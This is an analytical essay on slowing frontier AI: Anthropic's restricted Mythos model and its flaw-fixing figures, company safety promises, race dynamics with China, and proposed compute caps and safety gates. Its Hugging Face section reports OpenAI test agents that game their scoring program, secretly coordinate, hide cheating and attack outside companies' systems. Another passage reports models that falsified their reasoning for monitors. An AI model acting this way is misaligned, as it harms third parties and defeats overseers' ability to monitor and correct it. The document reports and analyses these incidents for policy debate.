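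Finding a software flaw can help a developer repair it or a criminal break in. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, perhaps to less careful users, and wanted the organisations behind important software to start repairing it first. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

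When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it could only guess at how the model might be misused, whereas Anthropic could point to real flaws, some already repaired. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic also published a 244-page description of Mythos, the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The test results in Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) suggest that it was. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

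Anthropic later released restricted versions of similarly capable models to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos.

In October Anthropic also created three levels of special access for security professionals. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that, in a test of 50 cybersecurity tasks, the filters on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 for users at the lowest level. The filters blocked none for users at the next level, whose work includes authorised attacks on their clients' systems. The model completed 34 of the tasks at that level, as many as it did without safeguards, so preventing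 misuse there depends almost entirely on how well Anthropic vets users.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Withholding a model makes software safer only if defenders fix flaws in the meantime. The best public record of such fixes covers open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searches this software for flaws with Mythos and its other models and publishes the totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

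| Open-source flaws, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

In November, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck published a critical review based on Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. He counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By his count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws, compared with 12% by Anthropic's. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributed the difference to how each count defines a fix, since Anthropic's total of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have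 released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. KIberblick also pointed out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain the review's harsh tone but doesn't make its figures wrong.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. The dashboard suggests faster progress. It showed 421 patched flaws in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and 208 more about two months later. But the number of reports in the ledger rose by almost 2,800 over the same period. At the dashboard's recent rate, maintainers would need about three and a half years to deal with the 4,458 reports still open, even if Anthropic sent no more.

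Many of those reports may describe problems that don't need fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers, without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck describes, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor ones, and nine awaited a decision. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but they checked only about a sixth of the total. Claude also tends to overstate how serious flaws are. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

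Anthropic accepts that finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. In its May update, the company said that people had to confirm each flaw, report it and design a repair, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. It also gave reasons to expect more repairs later, including that maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw.

The partners seem to have done better with their own software. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said in October that the project had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That number comes from a survey of some of the partners, so outsiders can't check it, and it counts flaws found rather than fixed. Mozilla's result is more informative, since its 271 repairs to one version of Firefox outnumber all the fixes marked in Anthropic's ledger. A company can repair its own code as soon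 as it finds a flaw, while a volunteer must first check whether a stranger's report is correct.

### What ends a head start

Holding a model back from the public gives defenders a head start if they can use it to search software for flaws while attackers can't. Attackers can't later use any flaw that defenders repair in that time, provided that users install the repair. If nobody repairs anything, the head start doesn't reduce the danger, however long it lasts.

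Defenders' head start ends when attackers get a comparable model. Another developer may release one without adequate safeguards, or a thief may copy the weights. Attackers may also use somebody else's access to the restricted model. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* links to a report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. Each new partner adds more defenders but also another place where access could leak.

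The head start can end sooner for a single flaw, because a published repair shows attackers where the weakness was, and they can then target people who have not installed it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that Anthropic plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws, starting in January 2027. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers can increasingly find the same flaws themselves, but it puts more pressure on volunteers who are already behind.

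It is hard to measure how many attacks the restriction prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, so it doubts that the flaws are much use to attackers. But attacks would also be rare if the restriction worked, because defenders heard about the flaws first and most attackers did not have Mythos.

The case for restricting access in April is still strong. Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards good enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. An unrestricted release would have given attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day, and attackers need only one serious unrepaired flaw. Defenders would have had to wait for human maintainers to make repairs, as they do now, and attackers could have acted in the meantime.

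That case weakens as the filters improve. A public model that refuses to attack but can still check code would help many more defenders than a model limited to 200 organisations. Public models less capable than Mythos were already useful by May, when businesses had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those businesses were repairing their own code, though, which is easier than getting volunteers to repair it.

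### The attack on Hugging Face

Restricting access to a model protects against misuse by people outside the company, but not against the model doing something dangerous during the company's own tests.

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. Most of the agents ran on a research model meant only for internal use, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and took over part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing company.

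Besides looking for solutions, the agents looked for ways to convince the scoring program that they had solved the tasks properly. Most already had the correct answer but expected the program to reject it because they had not obtained it legitimately. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for this, so the agents' attacks on other companies did not improve their scores.

OpenAI thinks several features of the model's training and testing contributed. During training, the model had increasingly looked for ways to cheat, and some of those attempts had earned rewards. Other training had taught agents to work in teams, and they seem to have kept doing so when they were supposed to work alone. The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed, which suggests that agents facing tasks that seemed impossible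 kept trying when they should have stopped.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents often tried to hide the cheating from the scoring program but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

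OpenAI found that some agents called the attack unethical and declined to join, and that others objected to particular tactics. Hugging Face said that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, noticed that the attacker ran destructive commands on the company's cloud systems only as simulations. The agents don't seem to have been trying to do damage, but hundreds of them joined an attack that no person had ordered.

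OpenAI and Hugging Face have published enough to reconstruct when people noticed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first unauthorised message during training |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, but its leaders don't understand the significance of the messages |
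| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were involved |

Hugging Face told the public about the attack three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off, partly because OpenAI protected its internal tests less well than its public products. It had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later test, the instructions and software that normally surround a model in ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, but it had not been running an equivalent system on these tests.

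Outsiders haven't confirmed those claims about safeguards. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to examine the agents' behaviour, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July, but not the safeguards or OpenAI's response. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific (2026). They did receive about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and took no payment.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the research model's weights and paused some training. It now requires that any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have its reasoning monitored whenever it uses tools in training or tests. Other companies have had similar, usually milder problems. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

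The incident does not support releasing models sooner. OpenAI would still have needed to test the research model, and releasing it would have spread the same tendencies to many more places, though with better safeguards. But the incident shows that the first safeguards must be in place when a model starts acting on a computer, which can be months before anyone decides whether to release it.

### Models that staff doubt anyone can release

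*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in tests. They said some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

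Mills doesn't estimate how many employees have such doubts. Two dozen sources are a tiny share of the thousands who work at the two companies, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But neither company disputed the report in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company.

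One idea under discussion is for AI companies to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell products that rely on them, for instance in science or mathematics. This would limit misuse, since a few thousand employees are easier to vet and watch than millions of customers, but it would do much less to prevent loss of control. A company's own network may be the worst place for a model that nobody can control, because it contains the weights of other models and the machines that train new ones. During the July incident, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

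Internal use would also keep speeding up AI research. Axios reported that by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. A company that stopped releasing models would earn less and might eventually have to buy fewer chips, but its research wouldn't have to slow down until then.

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April for much the same reason. But outsiders can't easily judge how good the filters need to be, because a filter that stops every task in a test may still fail against someone who spends weeks looking for a way past it.

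Better filters would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face only if OpenAI had also used them in its internal tests. Anthropic's pause on release therefore doesn't address most of the danger from internal use, which is left to its other measures, such as delaying its next training run and waiting 14 days before using new models for capabilities research.

### Who gets to use and check a private model

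A company that restricts access to a model also decides who gets help. Several of the richest companies in the world were among the first to protect their products with Mythos, while their smaller competitors had to wait. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported that Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own computers during the July attack. Organisations under attack have to use whatever models they can get that day, and many will never be selected as partners.

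Giving the makers of widely used software privileged access to a model is easy to defend for a few months, because their repairs protect everyone who uses that software, but harder if the public never gets comparable models. An AI company might then keep to itself a model that is the best in the world at science, programming and strategy, and choose which customers could benefit. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety. Those same executives would control the private models, and fewer outsiders would understand what the models could do.

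Private models are also harder to check. In 2025, millions of users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, but the public might never have heard of OpenAI's research model if it had not attacked another company. Fortune (2026) reported that two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI published its full report five weeks after the admission, and Forlini (2026) wrote that the company had still left some matters undisclosed.

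A company can keep a model private without keeping it secret, as Anthropic did when it described Mythos at length but did not release it. Keeping individual flaws secret can be reasonable, because publishing a flaw before it is repaired would help attackers. Schneier criticised Anthropic for withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. This lets outsiders confirm that Anthropic had recorded the finding, though not that the finding was important.

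METR wants companies to record every incident of dangerous behaviour by their models and let independent investigators examine the most serious ones. Embedded evaluators could do some of this work if they may look at internal tests, choose their own questions and publish what they find. That would make it much harder for a company to hide a dangerous model. But if the company still withheld a model that evaluators had approved, a hospital, for example, couldn't use it to protect itself.

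## Whether one company or one country can slow down alone

People at AI companies often say that nobody can slow down alone. Investors add to the pressure, since roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI in July 2026, according to Axios. How much a developer can actually slow down depends on how far ahead it is, how much speed it gains by skipping precautions, and how much it cares whether a rival wins.

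### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ (mu) and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

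The larger µ is, the more skill decides who wins and the less a team can gain by cutting corners. Hostility between the teams, *e*, runs from 0, where the teams don't mind which of them succeeds, to 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The teams reach a balance, in which none can do better by changing its own choice, when

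*s* × *e*/µ = 1/*n*, or *s* = µ/(*e* × *n*).

If that is more than 1, they take full precautions. When µ is 2, five bitter rivals (*e* = 1) choose a safety level of 0.4, which makes the risk of disaster 60%, while two such rivals face no risk. The table gives the results for a µ of 2, including two cases in which the teams know more.

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
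|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility between them make a disaster more likely, though extra teams can lower the risk slightly if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Knowing more about capabilities increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the level of hostility. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it. Between bitter rivals (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3.

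If one of the five bitter rivals in the first case takes full precautions alone, its chance of winning under the same equations falls from 20% to about 3%. The risk of disaster falls only from 60% to 58% if the others carry on as before. If they adjust, the risk falls to about 50%, mostly because the cautious team is in effect out of contention and the others can take more care with one fewer competitor.

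That result assumes the teams start out alike. If the team that holds back was doing safety research the others relied on, its absence could make them more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues treat safety only as something that slows a team down, so nobody in the model learns to make AI safer, and no customer prefers a safer product. The model has one race with one winner, and the teams can't sign an agreement, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could help teams escape the race.

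Their warning about knowledge also concerns knowledge of capabilities, not of precautions. Publishing a measure of how advanced a model is, as Anthropic did with its loss curve in December, could make rivals hurry. Having evaluators confirm that a company's safeguards are in place might slow them down.

### What companies promise to do about rivals

A clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

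The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, attackers can use it, so a second one may add little to the overall risk. Several companies could use this reasoning to relax their precautions in turn, each staying slightly more careful than the worst, until the least careful company had set the standard for all. The promise to announce any change is more useful because outsiders can check it.

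Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following the recommendations alone.

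Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Tests often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. For instance, RAND had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

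Anthropic's staff got the first version of Mythos on the day the company changed its scaling policy. The timing may be a coincidence, since the employee who led the revision writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* of having pushed for it for about a year. The employee also accepts that Anthropic had given people the impression that it would pause alone. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and some no longer trust any laboratory's safety promises. Anthropic was at least open about the change, but if a company rewrites a promise when competition gets fierce, the promise doesn't bind it in the conditions it was written for.

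Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains three promises that depend on what its competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, a term that roughly means the models could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or AI has doubled the speed of progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
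| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise resembles the race model, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. None of the three promises covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the case people worry about most. For that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It has since delayed a training run, which is more than these promises require.

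The second promise could help a group of companies slow down together. If all of them made it and could see that the others were being careful, none would have to risk slowing down alone. But if each waited for proof from the others, none would start. Embedded evaluators could provide that proof, which is a strong reason for companies to admit them before agreeing on anything else.

### Which kinds of restraint spread

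Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer, through a "race to the top" in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices to win staff and customers. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it works without anyone directing it. He says it works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead.

There is some evidence that safety measures adopted by one company can spread. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Some companies also introduced filters to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators may be spreading too, because the White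 House Accord on Super Intelligence later advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

This is largely Anthropic's account of its own influence, and a rival that adopted a framework after Anthropic did may have had other reasons. Anthropic admits that part of the plan failed. It had hoped that when a model reached a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was usually too ambiguous.

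Companies have been much less likely to copy restraint that causes delays. Google kept its LaMDA chatbot from the public, but OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google then loosened its own reviews. According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. Google nevertheless released four models in seven weeks that autumn. Anthropic's delayed training run could become a counterexample, but by early December it was too soon to tell whether other companies would follow.

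A race to the top seems to work best for measures that are easy to copy and easy to see. A job candidate can read a company's safety policy before accepting an offer, but can hardly tell whether the company spent two extra months on a model, or whether it should have.

Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up. The race model gives a rough idea of how much extra caution a careful newcomer would have to inspire to make up for this. With a µ of 2 and hostility of 1, a fifth team lowers everyone's safety from 0.5 to 0.4, so the newcomer would have to raise it by a quarter just to undo the effect of joining. Nobody can measure whether Anthropic has done that, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic.

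### Why companies can't simply agree

Competition law makes a joint slowdown harder to arrange. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such deals usually harm customers. A court could view a promise between two AI companies to delay their next models in much the same way. Amodei says some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

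Under antitrust law, a company may still slow down by itself and publish what it would do if others became more careful. This is one attraction of conditional promises such as Anthropic's. Sharing news of a safety flaw is easier to defend than agreeing with competitors on a release date. But the agreements that would slow development most, such as a common cap on computing power, are among the hardest to distinguish from a cartel.

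David Sacks's suggestion that Anthropic and OpenAI promise each other not to create superintelligence runs into this problem, because he also opposes the exemption that might make such a promise safe to sign. The fear of a cartel is reasonable, since the leading companies could use an exemption to hold back products and keep prices high. A law that set the same limit for every company would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be following a rule rather than making a deal with each other.

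### How far behind China is

Countries have the same problem, but no competition authority can block an agreement between them. American officials worry mainly about China, and estimates of how far China is behind the frontier vary with the measure used.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open models since 2024 have been roughly two to six months behind at launch, with no clear trend.

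Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task they can complete. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, compared leading American and Chinese laboratories and put the American lead at six to nine months.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Best Chinese open model and public closed models (Raschka) | 93 days |
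| Best American open model and public closed models (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Open and closed models, by length of task (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
| American and Chinese laboratories (Wang) | 6 to 9 months |

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic used Mythos internally for months without releasing it to the public, so the real lead over open models could be months longer. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also warns against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because each benchmark suits the models of its time.

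The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then estimated which chips Huawei had installed. They estimated that the site's computing power is equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The likely range is 36,000 to 141,000 chips, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. They expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

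Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing power, and Parrack estimates about nine times. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China only needs to gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the Americans, so national totals aren't what matters. China seemed able to do this when the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips. It is harder now that one American site has the computing power of more than a million H100s, although a government could still combine several sites or favour one company.

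### What a lead of a few months allows

Suppose two countries normally advance at the same speed and one is three months ahead. If the leader stops completely, its lead lasts three months. If it works at half speed, its lead lasts six months, but it does three months' work in that time. Either way, the other country catches up once the leader has delayed its own progress by three months, the length of its original lead.

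By that estimate, even nine months would be less than the year or two Amodei wants for safety research, and far less than the many years Lifland thinks are necessary.

A lead would last longer during a slowdown if the slowdown also held back the followers. mtslive, in *America First*, finds it plausible that pacing American companies would also slow open models elsewhere, because their developers learn from American ones. If half of China's speed came from copying, and American companies stopped producing anything new to copy, a three-month lead would last six months. Theft shortens the lead. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights or the methods behind them, and sees time to improve security as one benefit of pacing.

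Parrack also argues that the United States could slow its research alone, because its advantage in chips matters more than its lead of a few months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. By those figures, research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power. The American company could then match its rival's speed with 29% of its chips. With 57%, it would work about 1.4 times as fast as its rival and could use the other 43% for safety, security and customers. Parrack adds that even if the two countries' models were equal, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China.

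This is the best argument that one country can slow down alone, but its central claim is hard to test. If more chips made American research so much faster, the lead should have been growing, and Raschka's figures show no such trend. The followers may be keeping up by copying, as mtslive suggests. They would then have less to copy as they caught up, and the American advantage in chips would start to matter. But if Chinese researchers are making better use of their chips, the United States might not regain a lead it gave up by slowing down.

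Parrack's point that haste also causes delays has better support. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Working more slowly sets a developer back less than it seems to if accidents would otherwise delay it by months.

### Export controls and the hotline

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They consider Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030, partly because of these restrictions. Such restrictions can therefore preserve an American advantage for years, but they don't affect models that Chinese companies already have.

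In November 2026, the US government and American laboratories also acted to stop Chinese companies from smuggling in chips, renting them abroad, and training on American models' outputs. Parekh writes that the American lead has grown to nine months, from between three and six. Raschka's measurement a few days later does not show this growth for public models, though chip controls would take time to have an effect. Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, expected Congress to impose more controls but thought it should go further.

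Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it first secures its advantage in computing power. But China might conclude that an agreement to slow down would lock in its disadvantage. In the race model, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful, but greater hostility makes it less careful, and a policy that doubled both would leave its safety unchanged.

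The US and Chinese governments have agreed on little so far. In September 2026, in connection with a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. After an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, a hotline could let one government quickly warn the other and explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But it wouldn't limit how fast either country develops AI, and it wouldn't include the inspections that the proposed treaties would require.

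## How much delay the proposed limits would produce

Proposals for slowing AI developers restrict different things, and some would produce much less delay than one might expect. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts them into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, mainly computing power, that go into making AI more capable. Safety gates stop development until a company meets a safety standard. Speed limits cap the amount of progress allowed in a given time.

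Leicht wants governments to prepare all three and use them in sequence. If politicians become frightened before anyone has worked out the details, he expects they will do something blunt, such as shutting down one or two laboratories.

### Caps on computing power for research

A research compute cap limits how much computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. The company can use its other chips to serve customers or do safety research. This approach appeals even to some people who dislike regulation. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to running its models for users, and Leicht sees a similar idea in David Sacks's doubts about recursive self-improvement.

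*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) describes one version of these limits. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. Outside auditors with extensive access would check the split. The company would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety research, so any capability research hidden there would be available to its rivals. The auditors therefore wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety.

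Such a cap could slow research a great deal. Suppose a company now uses half its chips for capability research and has to cut that to 5%. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Parrack's figures for American and Chinese companies roughly imply, research would run at about a third of its former speed. But the amount of computing power in that 5% would grow with the company's total. If the total doubled every six months, the company would have as much computing power for research as before the cut after about 20 months. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares. They suggest using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some secret tests to make it harder to game.

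Counting chips is fairly easy, but telling what they are doing is harder. In reinforcement learning, a company runs a model on many tasks and scores the outputs, and much of that work looks like serving customers. A company could also sell computing time to a friendly firm that did research on its behalf. Auditors would also need to read code and contracts to catch either practice.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a starting point by reporting how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its agents. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures. Figures collected before a cap exists are useful because the company has no cap to evade yet.

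### Gates that require a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. At a gate, a company would have to get one accepted by a regulator or licensed assessor before it could train or use its next model. Amodei's proposal would work in much the same way, blocking models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match.

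The delay from a gate depends on how convincing a company's safety case is, so a company might pass on the first day or wait for years. In principle this is the best way to pace AI, because the delay lasts as long as the danger does. Lifland and colleagues agree, and think the ideal rule would cap risk, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer methods even if those were ten times less efficient, and could go faster when they had a strong safety case.

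They still don't want governments to rely on safety cases now. Assessors would need more time to prepare and might do the job badly. Risk assessment is also subjective, so a careless or malicious government could more easily misuse it. In December, Lifland again preferred compute caps to Amodei's thresholds.

A risk of 1% per month adds up to about 11% over a year, which few people would call safe, and no existing test can distinguish it from a monthly risk of 0.1% or 5%. Even the narrower question of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic was hard to answer. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

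A company can also influence the result, because it writes the argument and knows far more about the model than the assessor does. If it is allowed to choose its assessor, it can look for a lenient one. The result may also be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better during the test.

An independent assessor with full access would help, but the public might still have to trust the conclusion. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could share its main conclusions, say that the company had redacted evidence, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it removed details that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but officials deciding whether a model may pass a gate would need to see those details.

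The AI Futures Project's objection is convincing against a gate used alone. It is weaker against Amodei's plan, which also includes a waiting period that would cause some delay even if assessors approved every model.

### Limits based on perplexity

Pachocki's common limits are also gates, and each is set by perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token. Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64. A model that gave all four tokens the same probability would need about 0.354 for each, or one in 2.83, to match that product. The perplexity is therefore 2.83, and its natural logarithm, the loss, is 1.04. If the model had given every correct token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2 and its loss 0.69.

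In the figures Pachocki published, loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. This means that the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. That probability passes 50% at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities.

These steps may be larger than they look. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

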